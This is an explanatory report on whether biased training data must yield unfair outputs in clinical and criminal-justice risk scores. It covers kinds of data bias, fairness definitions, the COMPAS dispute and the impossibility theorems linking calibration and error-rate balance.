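# Can biased training data yield fair AI outputs? Fairness definitions, corrections and audits in clinical and legal AI

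## What do "biased data" and "fair output" mean?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether the predictions and decisions of computer models treat groups of people, such as racial groups or the sexes, justly. Hospitals use such models to choose which patients get extra care after discharge. US courts use them to estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss a hearing or be arrested again. Developers build the models from records of past patients and defendants, whom doctors, police officers and judges did not always treat alike.

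Many people conclude that the models must go wrong in the same way. Their slogan is "bias in, bias out", which the legal scholar Mayson adapted from the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out" in *Bias In, Bias Out*, a 2019 article in the Yale Law Journal. In its weak form, the slogan means that biased data can produce unfair outputs, which hardly anybody denies. This report tests the strong form, that biased data must produce unfair outputs, which one sound exception is enough to refute.

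Both forms appear in the literature. Mayson writes that "a racially unequal past will necessarily produce racially unequal outputs". Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) write more cautiously in *ProbLog4Fairness* that models trained on biased data "typically inherit" its biases. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, the economists Rambachan and Roth (2020) treat the strong form as folk wisdom that needs testing, though they grant that biased data can produce biased algorithms. These writers do not all mean the same thing by bias. Mayson means that if black people were arrested more often than white people in the past, arrest will be predicted more often for black people too. Rambachan and Roth have in mind data generated by the decisions of officials who discriminate. Someone could accept Mayson's sentence and still reject the strong form, because unequal outputs are not always unfair. Assessing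 either form therefore requires defining "biased" and "unfair", which takes some knowledge of how the models work.

### From past cases to a decision

A model of this kind learns from past cases. Each case has features, which are facts known at the time (such as age, blood values or earlier convictions), and a label, which is what the records show happened afterwards. During training, a computer adjusts the weights on the features until the predictions for these cases are as close as possible to their labels.

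Logistic regression is a common method in medicine. It adds the weights of a patient's features to a starting value and converts the sum z into a probability, called a risk score, with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose that a model trained on old discharge records to predict return to hospital has a starting value of −2.5, a weight of 0.7 for an emergency admission and a weight of 0.9 for low haemoglobin (the oxygen carrier in blood). A patient with both features has z = −0.9, which gives a 29% probability of returning. A patient with neither has z = −2.5, which gives 8%.

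The HOSPITAL score, which predicts readmission within 30 days of discharge, is a real example. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) examined it and three other readmission models, all logistic regressions, for possible bias. The score's weights are converted to whole points for use at the bedside. In the simplified version, which *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models* reproduces, an emergency admission, low haemoglobin and low sodium each add 1 point, and discharge from a cancer ward adds 2. Two to five hospital admissions in the past year add 2 points, more than five add 5, and length of stay also counts. Researchers have validated the score on more than 136,000 patients in six countries, according to *The Early HOSPITAL Score to Predict 30-Day Readmission Soon After Hospitalization*.

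The courtroom counterpart is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation, built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. APPR, a project that helps courts use the PSA, explains in *How the PSA Works* that the tool uses nine factors to estimate three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. The first two are scored from 1 to 6, and the third gets a flag that is either present or absent, according to the description of the *PSA Scoring App*.

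To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold c and act on everyone whose score S reaches it. That choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose missing a person who will reoffend is k times as bad as flagging a person who will not. The expected harm is then 1 − S for flagging and k × S for not flagging, so flagging does less expected harm once S exceeds 1 / (1 + k). Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates of k for reoffending that run from 2.6 to 15 and beyond. For the same model and the same defendants, the threshold would be 28% if k is 2.6 and 6% if k is 15. Statistics cannot settle which threshold is right. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, therefore argue for separating the fairness of a score from the fairness of the decisions based on it. The PSA separates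 scores from decisions in practice, because each jurisdiction draws up its own table linking scores to conditions of release and a judge makes the final decision.

Training fits the score to the recorded label, which may not be what the hospital or the court cares about. A model's target is what it is meant to predict, and a proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the target during training. Both tools rely on proxy labels. Readmission reflects how much care patients use, which Wang and colleagues distinguish from how much they need, and Mayson calls arrest a "poor proxy" for crime.

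### Five kinds of data bias

Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that the term "biased data" covers too many problems to help solve any of them. They imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and she reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates job candidates based on scores people gave to earlier candidates, and it rates women too low. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes because the new scores come from the same raters. The remedy depends on the kind of bias, so it is useful to distinguish the kinds.

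Label bias is a proxy label that departs from the target more, or in another direction, for one group than for another. The human ratings above are a case of it. For another, suppose that a clinic wants to predict severe pain and trains its model on prescriptions of strong painkillers. Of every 100 patients in severe pain, doctors gave the drug to 80 in group A and to 50 in group B. A model that fits these records well will rate B's pain too low, since 50 of its 100 sufferers count as free of severe pain and only 20 of A's do. Writing Y for the target, L for the recorded label and G for the group,

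When Y = 1, the probability that L = 1 is 0.8 if G = A but 0.5 if G = B.

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study a one-sided version, in which each positive case in the disadvantaged group has a fixed probability of being recorded as negative and group A's labels stay correct. In the general case described by Adriaensen and colleagues, a yes-or-no label needs four probabilities: how often a true yes becomes a no, and how often a true no becomes a yes, in each group. These must come from knowledge of the field or from a sample of cases with both the biased and the correct label. If a computer learns them from the biased labels along with the model, several different answers fit the data equally well.

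Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for people who received a particular decision. Bail is the standard example. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, a released defendant may appear for trial or commit a crime, but a detained defendant can do neither, so the outcome the tool is supposed to predict doesn't exist for detained defendants. Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants in group B and 90 of them reoffend. Nobody knows what the other 400 would have done, so the share of the whole group that would reoffend if released could be anywhere from 9% (none of the 400) to 49% (all of them).

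*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets Z = 1 for people whose outcome Y was observed and Z = 0 for the rest, so the data contain the product Z × Y in place of Y. The problem is worse when the judge also sees things that are not recorded in the file, such as a defendant's manner in court. Released and detained people with identical files may then differ in risk, and in general the data only narrow the answer to a range. To get a single number, an analyst must assume that among people with the same file the judge's choice was unrelated to their risk, and that every kind of defendant had some chance of release. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, list two shortcuts that people take when no defendant of a certain kind was released. One is to extend the pattern found among released defendants,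 and the other is to assume that everyone of that kind would have offended. They consider the second convenient but unlikely to be true.

Under-representation means that a group, or its positive cases, appears in the data less often than in the population. Suppose 90 patients from a remote district share a certain pattern of blood values, and 60 of them have a disease. Flagging everyone with that pattern is right two times out of three. But if 40 of the 60 sick patients are diagnosed at another hospital, the records hold 20 sick patients and 30 healthy ones, and the rule with the fewest errors on those records is to flag nobody with the pattern. The proportions come from an illustration in Blum and Stangl, where two thirds of the disadvantaged group's positive cases drop out at random and the lowest-error rule changes from yes to no. A milder problem can arise even when no cases are lost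 disproportionately. Suresh and Guttag point out that if a group makes up 5% of the population, even a perfectly drawn sample contains few of its members, and predictions for them will be less reliable.

Faulty measurement affects the features. The HOSPITAL score offers an opening for it, because its rules count a patient whose haemoglobin nobody tested as normal. Whether doctors test some groups less than others will vary from place to place, but suppose that they test 95 of every 100 anaemic patients in group A and 60 of every 100 in group B. Then 5 patients in A and 40 in B lose a point that they should have had, and B looks healthier than it is. (Suresh and Guttag use "measurement bias" for errors in features and labels alike. The two are worth separating, since an error in a feature distorts what the model knows about a person, and an error in the label distorts what it learns to predict.)

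The last kind of biased data is an accurate record of an unjust world. Suppose a town housed group B next to a smelter, and asthma now affects 20% of B and 10% of A. Every diagnosis is correct, the records include everyone, and a model trained on them predicts B's asthma very well. Mitchell and colleagues call this societal bias and distinguish it from statistical bias, a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is. Label bias, selective labels, under-representation and faulty measurement are all mismatches, and someone who knew the size of the mismatch could in principle correct it, but the asthma records have no mismatch to correct. Whether the model does harm depends on its use. A health service that sends inhalers to people with high scores helps the group the town wronged, while an insurer that raises premiums on the same scores charges that group more for an illness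 the town caused.

One dataset can have several of these faults. Arrest records, for instance, may reflect both where the police patrol and how past injustice shaped crime itself.

### Fairness between groups

The most common definitions of a fair output compare groups. Let D = 1 mean that the model flags a person and Y = 1 mean that the person actually has the outcome, such as illness or reoffending.

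Demographic parity asks the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).

The formula does not include the outcome Y, which is the definition's main advantage when outcomes are hidden or badly recorded. The definition also suits people who think that a difference in outcomes between groups is itself unjust, or that the difference exists only in the records. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. A bank could satisfy the definition by lending to creditworthy applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. And if the groups differ in their base rate (the share of a group that truly has the outcome), a model that was right about every person would fail.

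Their own proposal looks at people with the same outcome. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate (the share of people with the outcome whom the model flags) in each group:

P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).

Equalized odds adds the same requirement for the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the model flags:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).

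A perfect model always passes both tests. The name "equal opportunity" fits cases in which the flag is a benefit, since Hardt and colleagues had in mind people who would repay a loan and deserve the chance to get one. It also fits flagging patients who need extra care. In a bail hearing the flag is a burden, and the people with the strongest complaint are those the tool marks as dangerous who would not have reoffended. The false positive rate measures how often the tool makes this error, and equal opportunity does not constrain it.

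Predictive parity turns the question round and starts from the flagged people. It requires the same positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, in each group:

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).

Mitchell and colleagues associate error rates with the perspective of the people being judged, who want the same treatment as others who behave as they do. They associate predictive parity with the perspective of the decision-maker, who sees the flag and has to act before knowing the outcome.

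Calibration within groups applies to the score S itself. Among people with a score of s, a share s should have the outcome, in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g.

If a score of 30% means a 30% risk for men and a 45% risk for women, a doctor who knows this has good reason to treat a man and a woman with the same score differently. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, see removing that incentive as the point of requiring calibration. Chouldechova uses the term more loosely, calling a score well-calibrated if people with equal scores reoffend equally often in both groups, even if that rate differs from the score. A score of 50% that goes with a 30% reoffending rate in both groups would therefore meet her definition but not the stricter one.

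Calibration is also easy to achieve. A model that gives everyone their group's base rate, say 20% in group A and 10% in group B, is perfectly calibrated, but it gives sick and healthy members of the same group the same score. Petersen and colleagues therefore also ask that a model rank people with the outcome above people without it similarly well in each group. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) regard calibration as generally desirable but say it does little to guarantee that the resulting decisions are equitable.

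### Fairness to one person

Every definition so far is about averages, and a model can get an average right while treating some individuals absurdly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start instead from the principle of individual fairness: similar people should get similar treatment. To make it exact they assume a measure d(x, y), between 0 and 1, of how much two people x and y differ in the respects that matter for the task. If p(x) is the chance that the model flags person x, the requirement for a yes-or-no decision is

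|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

Two patients at a distance of 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points in their chance of getting extra care. A sharp threshold easily breaks this rule. With a cut-off at 20%, a patient at 19.9% has no chance of extra care and a patient at 20.1% is certain to get it. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the decision be partly random. They hope that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply the measure of similarity that sets these distances and keep it open to public revision, but they call justifying such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their scheme. If the distance between two patients comes from the same flawed records as the model, the flaw passes into the fairness test.

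The simplest approach, called fairness through unawareness, is to leave out the group variable, such as race or sex. The model can still discriminate, because other features can reveal the group, as a postcode may reveal race. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which leaving race out creates unfairness. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer who sets prices by colour alone will overcharge that group. A linear model that uses both colour and race avoids this, because the race term removes the part of the colour preference that is unrelated to driving.

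Counterfactual fairness is their name for the standard that the colour-only price fails. A decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. With U for the background facts about the person that group membership does not cause, and D[G := B] for the decision after setting the group to B, the condition for a member of A with features x is

P(D[G := A] = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(D[G := B] = 1 | X = x, G = A),

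where both sides draw on the same U. For the owner of a red car the calculation runs in three steps. The analyst infers from the car and the driver's race how aggressive the driver probably is, then changes the race in a causal model of the situation, and then works out afresh which colour the driver would have chosen and what price would follow. If the price moves, the insurer's rule is unfair.

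Counterfactual fairness requires more than passing a counterfactual swap test, which runs the same case with only the person's group changed and compares the outputs. In the insurance example, the swap changes the driver's race but leaves the car red. A model that doesn't use race as an input passes every swap test automatically, yet in that example it overcharges. An accurate prediction can also fail counterfactual fairness. If prejudiced employers keep members of a group out of work, and being out of work leads to unpaid loans, then a perfectly correct forecast of default depends on the group and fails the test. In its basic form, the definition therefore requires correcting predictions that accurately reflect injustice, which equalized odds does not.

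Counterfactual fairness requires a causal model, and the data alone do not settle which causal model is right. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any algorithm that satisfies counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to satisfy counterfactual fairness. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replies that different causal models can fit the same observations yet disagree about what would have happened to a given person. For any algorithm with demographic parity, one can therefore construct a causal model that fits the data and makes the algorithm counterfactually unfair. Silva co-authored the original definition and so is not a neutral party, but the argument looks right, because equal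 percentages describe the observed population and do not determine what would have happened to a particular person. The argument does not affect Rosenblatt's experimental results. On several datasets, two simple methods that keep the order of people within each group beat three algorithms designed for counterfactual fairness on fairness, accuracy and speed.

### One model, two groups

The same model can meet one group definition of fairness and fail another. In an example with two groups of 1,000 people each, the base rate is 20% in group A and 10% in group B, and the model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both.

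| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the outcome | 200 | 100 |
| True positives (flagged, have the outcome) | 160 | 80 |
| False negatives (not flagged, have the outcome) | 40 | 20 |
| False positives (flagged, do not have it) | 80 | 90 |
| True negatives (not flagged, do not have it) | 720 | 810 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
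| Positive predictive value | 67% | 47% |
| Share of the group flagged | 24% | 17% |

The model satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity. It fails demographic parity because it flags 240 people in group A and 170 in group B. It also fails predictive parity, since 67% of the people flagged in A have the outcome (160 of 240), compared with 47% in B (80 of 170). The percentages differ because B has fewer people with the outcome, who can become true positives, and more people without it, who can become false positives.

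If the flag means extra care, a sick person has the same chance of getting help in either group, and many people would call that fair. If it means detention before trial, an innocent person in either group runs the same 10% risk of being detained. That also sounds fair, but most of the people detained in B would have stayed out of trouble, unlike most of those detained in A. A judge who knew only the tool's overall record and that a defendant was flagged would put the risk at 59% (240 true positives among 410 flagged people). That is too low for A and too high for B, so the flag, read as a score, is not calibrated within groups either.

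Even if every record behind the table were complete and correct, the model would still fail demographic parity and predictive parity, because the base rates differ. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this sort of conflict between fairness definitions is unavoidable outside special cases. A failed fairness test therefore does not prove that a model has picked up a bias from its data. The strong form of "bias in, bias out" is not definitely true or false until someone specifies which bias went in and which fairness definition the output is supposed to violate.

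## Why can no risk score satisfy every definition of fairness?

The best-known dispute in the field arose from the conflict between equalized odds and predictive parity. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the errors of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, disadvantaged black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the score predicted equally well for black and white defendants, and both sides could support their claims with the same records.

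### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. It turns a defendant's answers to a questionnaire into a score from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained the scores that Broward County, Florida, had recorded in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new arrests within two years. Northpointe labels scores of 5 to 7 medium risk and 8 to 10 high risk. The journalists treated both as a flag, because the company's own guide says that both draw more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. These are their counts, with the rates that follow from them:

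| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among people who did have a new arrest, it had failed to flag 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Northpointe pointed instead to the positive predictive values, which were similar for the two groups, and argued that error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a score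 might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's, which is much the same distinction that Mitchell and colleagues draw.

The error rate among people with no new arrest is easy to confuse with the error rate among people flagged as higher risk. ProPublica wrote in its reply to Northpointe that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified, compared with 23% of white ones. But 45% is the share of black defendants without a new arrest who were flagged. Among flagged defendants, 37% of black defendants (805 of 2,174) and 41% of white defendants (349 of 854) had no new arrest, so by this measure the errors fall slightly more often on white defendants.

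Critics also disputed ProPublica's analysis. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder on the US federal courts' website, concludes that ProPublica used faulty statistics and data analysis and failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. Northpointe objected that counting medium scores as flags inflated the false positives. ProPublica answered in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that flagging only high scores makes the disparity worse, because black defendants who had no new arrest are then three times as likely to be flagged as their white counterparts.

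*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that ProPublica's two-year dataset included too many reoffenders because of a mistake over the cutoff for screening dates. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction also changes the positive predictive values, but it barely changes the false positive rates, which are calculated only from people without a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

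ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later arrests. This is weaker evidence than the error rates because the adjustment covers only some of the facts that could affect a COMPAS score. The remaining difference might come from questionnaire answers that the analysis left out.

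### Why the two tests conflict

Chouldechova showed that the pattern in the COMPAS table is no coincidence. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The model correctly flags TPR × p × N of them, where TPR is the true positive rate, and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N, where FPR is the false positive rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) fixes the ratio between these two numbers: for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. At a PPV of 67%, that is one wrong flag for every two correct flags. Putting these facts together gives

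FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and true positive rate, the last two factors are equal. The first factor, the odds of having the outcome, still differs if the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ too.

In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, the base rates are 20% in group A and 10% in group B. The formula gives A a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 10%. B had the same error rates as A, but its PPV was only 47%, compared with 67% for A. If B's PPV rises to 67% and its true positive rate stays at 80%, its false positive rate falls to 0.111 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 4.4%. B's 80 correct flags would then come with 40 wrong ones instead of 90, and healthy or law-abiding members of A would face more than twice the risk of a wrong flag that their counterparts in B face. B can't keep its false positive rate at 10% by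 catching more true cases, because that would require a true positive rate of 180%.

The false positive rate of COMPAS for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and the same formula can split this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, and the higher true positive rate for black defendants contributes 1.38. Their slightly higher PPV lowers the ratio by a factor of 0.85. This calculation doesn't establish what caused the gap, but it shows that base rates alone did not determine it, since it also depended on where Northpointe set the cutoffs.

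According to ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, Chouldechova reinterpreted the Broward scores so that they were wrong equally often about black and white defendants. This met ProPublica's test but failed Northpointe's, because the PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants while rising from 63% to 69% for black defendants.

Writing the formula in terms of odds also reveals a mistake in ProPublica's technical reply. The odds that a flagged person has the outcome equal the whole group's odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, TPR / FPR. The ratio therefore measures only how much a flag raises the odds. It was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica wrongly inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. Black defendants started from higher odds,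 and those who were flagged were still more likely to reoffend. In ProPublica's own table, 63% of them did, compared with 59% of flagged white defendants.

### The theorem for scores

A full risk score keeps information that a yes-or-no flag throws away, but it does not resolve the conflict between fairness definitions. Jon Kleinberg told ProPublica that he and his colleagues had at first hoped to fix the problem, but they proved that no risk score can meet three conditions at once, except in two special cases. The first condition is calibration within groups. The second, balance for the positive class, requires that people who have the outcome get the same average score in each group. The third, balance for the negative class, requires the same for people who do not have the outcome. These last two conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores.

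The proof needs only averages. Let m₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and m₀ the average score of people without it. Balance makes m₁ and m₀ the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Therefore

p_A = p_A × m₁ + (1 − p_A) × m₀,

p_B = p_B × m₁ + (1 − p_B) × m₀.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀).

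This can hold only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must be 1, and since scores lie between 0 and 1, everyone with the outcome must have a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

When groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions, but the only score guaranteed to do so gives everyone the shared base rate and therefore doesn't distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, including a panel of human experts.

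Demographic parity also conflicts with other definitions of fairness. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, consider three properties of a score: it has the same distribution in both groups (demographic parity), it has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, and a given score corresponds to the same probability of the outcome in both groups. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can have at most one of these properties. They trace such conflicts to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, long before COMPAS.

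The theorem in their title shows that if two groups' features differ in any way, a model can pass every test on a finite list and still fail some other test, even when the base rates are equal. But the failed test may not matter to anybody. For example, if one group of patients is taller on average, comparing average heights reveals a difference, but that doesn't show that a blood test treats the two groups unfairly. The theorem is a good reason not to treat a list of passed tests as proof of fairness, though it gives much weaker support to the claim that every model is unfair.

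All of these conflicts can arise without biased data, as in the table of two groups. Kleinberg and colleagues even assume that the scorer knows the true share of people with the outcome for every combination of features, which no real hospital or court does. The theorem therefore neither proves nor refutes "bias in, bias out".

Biased records can, however, create an apparent conflict between fairness definitions or hide a real one. If two groups offend equally often but the police arrest members of one group more often, the recorded base rates will differ. The COMPAS base rates are arrest rates, so they don't show by themselves how much the groups differ in offending.

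Clean data can lead to unequal errors for other reasons too. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) lists cases that are inherently hard to predict, samples with few members of a small group, and models too simple to capture a group's pattern. Than's formal result about finite samples is less decisive than he suggests. It shows that in the worst case the ratio of the two groups' error rates averages at least 1/4, but equal error rates would normally give a ratio of 1, which satisfies that bound.

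### How large is the conflict?

An impossibility theorem says that some unfairness must remain but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, supply an equation for the amount. They consider scores that are globally calibrated, which means that among all people with a score of s, a share s has the outcome, though the share may differ between groups. For any such score,

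imbalance among people with the outcome + imbalance among people without it + miscalibration within groups = mean squared error × [P(G = A | Y = 1) − P(G = A | Y = 0)].

On the left, imbalance is the difference in average score between members of A and B with the same outcome, and miscalibration is the difference in how often members of A and B with the same score have the outcome. The weights are larger for outcomes and scores that are common and that both groups share. On the right, the mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. The bracket compares A's share of the people with the outcome to its share of the people without it. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the total unfairness budget.

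In the example with two groups of 1,000, group A contains 200 of the 300 people with the outcome and 800 of the 1,700 without it, so the bracket is 0.667 − 0.471 = 0.196. A score with a mean squared error of 0.08 has a budget of 0.016. Halving the error to 0.04 halves the budget to 0.008.

The flag in that example can serve as a score of 59% for flagged people and 4% for everyone else, with a mean squared error of 0.079. Because this score satisfies equalized odds, both kinds of imbalance are zero and miscalibration accounts for the entire budget. Just under two thirds of the miscalibration comes from flagged people, who all score 59% although 67% of them in A and 47% in B have the outcome. The rest comes from people without a flag, who all score 4% although 5.3% of them in A and 2.4% in B have the outcome.

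The impossibility theorem follows from the identity. If all three terms on the left are zero, the right side must be zero too, so either the score makes no errors or the groups have the same base rate. The identity also shows that fairness does not always require giving up accuracy, contrary to a common belief, since greater accuracy shrinks the budget. But the budget is a net figure, so it can be small even when a large gap favours A among sick patients and another favours B among healthy patients. A more accurate model may also have a larger gap on the one measure that a court or hospital cares about.

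Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on COMPAS and three other standard datasets, covering income, credit and bank marketing. They trained four types of model with more and more features and recalibrated each one. As the error fell, total unfairness fell almost exactly along the predicted line. This is reassuring about real samples, but roughly this result was guaranteed because the relationship is a mathematical identity.

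In their second experiment, Elzayn and Goldin applied well-known fairness methods and found that those which reduced either imbalance or miscalibration tended to increase the other. The methods also tended to make the model less accurate, which enlarged the budget. As they penalised a COMPAS model more heavily for imbalance among reoffenders, the imbalance among people who did not reoffend eventually reversed direction. They treated the recorded outcomes as true in all of these measurements, and they acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness from mismeasured labels.

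The budget takes this simple form only for yes-or-no outcomes. In one of their examples, which can be read as medical, severity is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a test shows only whether a patient is above 0.5. Patients above 0.5 get a score of 0.75, and the rest get 0.25. Group A makes up 90% of the patients above 0.5 and 10% of those below, and within each of these ranges, group membership is unrelated to severity. Average severity is then 0.70 in A and 0.30 in B. Patients with the same score have the same average severity in both groups, and patients with the same severity always get the same score. There is therefore no conflict, even though the score is imperfect and the groups differ. The conflict would return if the hospital converted severity into a yes-or-no label with a cutoff at 0.7.

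*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens if groups need only be nearly equal. It starts with false positive rates, false negative rates (the share of people with the outcome whom the model misses) and overall accuracy. If each may differ between groups by up to γ and the base rates differ by d, the share of all pairs of error rates that remain possible is 4γ/d − 4γ²/d². With a margin of 5 percentage points, that share is 75% when base rates are 20 points apart and 100% when they are 10 points apart.

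Accuracy is easy to equalise, however, because a model whose false positive rate equals its false negative rate has the same accuracy at any base rate. When Bell and colleagues replaced accuracy with PPV, they found no such formula and used a computer to count the possible combinations of whole-number percentages. Across all pairs of base rates, there were 3,640 combinations when the groups had to match exactly and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 percentage points.

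They then used five real datasets on exams, loans, diabetes and US census topics. For each of 32 pairings of a task with an attribute such as sex or race, they searched for a set of people to flag that would make false positive rates, false negative rates and PPV similar across groups. Only three pairings had no such set, however many people were flagged.

One of the failures, the Ukrainian-language exam, had base rates just 6 points apart, at 4.3% for female and 10.7% for male students. A census task on travel times had a solution even though its base rates ranged from 49% to 69% across racial groups. Chouldechova's formula helps explain this difference because it depends on odds, not percentage points. The odds differed by a factor of 2.7 in the exam data and at most 2.4 in the travel data.

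These results are less encouraging than they look. The search used the true outcomes to pick people, so it showed that a fair set existed, not that a model could find it from the features. Margins in percentage points can also hide large relative gaps. In the diabetes data, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had diabetes, and fair sets existed only when 5% to 10% of patients were flagged. If 5% of patients are flagged and 70% of the flags are right, the flags reach fewer than 6% of the people with diabetes. One sex could then be several times as likely as the other to get help, even with a gap of only a few percentage points.

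Broward's base rates alone did not force COMPAS to have false positive rates as far apart as 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Approximate fairness was compatible with those base rates. For example, a flag could identify 50% of black and 55% of white reoffenders, with PPVs of 65% and 60%. The false positive rates would then be 28.5% and 23.8%, and the groups would differ by no more than 5 points on any of the three measures. This does not show that the information in COMPAS is good enough to achieve these rates.

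### Which definition should give way?

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that the conflict is less serious than it seems, because most of the definitions are not requirements of fairness. In his view, only calibration within groups might be one. He imagines people who each flip a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm that predicts heads whenever the label is above 50%. The algorithm treats every label the same way and nobody could predict better, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair to anyone.

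Now put the people in two rooms. In room A, half of the coins have an 80% chance of heads and half have a 20% chance. In room B, three quarters have a 60% chance and one quarter have a 20% chance. Half of all flips in each room should land heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet the expected results differ on every measure:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged as heads | 50% | 75% |
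| True positive rate | 80% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |

The algorithm fails demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, and passes only calibration. If it is fair, none of the definitions it fails can be necessary for fairness.

A more general objection to comparing error rates is that they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. In the coin example, Room B has many coins just above the threshold, and these produce many wrong flags. *Algorithmic Fairness with Monotone Likelihood Ratios* states formally that if a model is calibrated across two groups, differences in their error rates follow from differences in their risk distributions. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that defining fairness by equal error rates has deep statistical limitations, though they find it understandable that people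 take unequal rates as a sign of a flawed algorithm or flawed data.

*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden that Hertweck wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. They argue that morally different types of prediction call for different fairness constraints, so a conclusion about coins does not necessarily apply to people.

There is good reason to doubt that it does, because a coin's label gives its exact chance of heads, whereas a defendant's score depends on which facts the developer collected. Suppose half the 60% coins in room B actually have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 30% chance, but nobody had tried to distinguish them. The 60% label would still be perfectly calibrated. Telling the two kinds apart would cut room B's false positive rate from 60% to 7.5%. People in room B would have a legitimate complaint about the original labels, and the error rates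 would have hinted at the problem when calibration could not.

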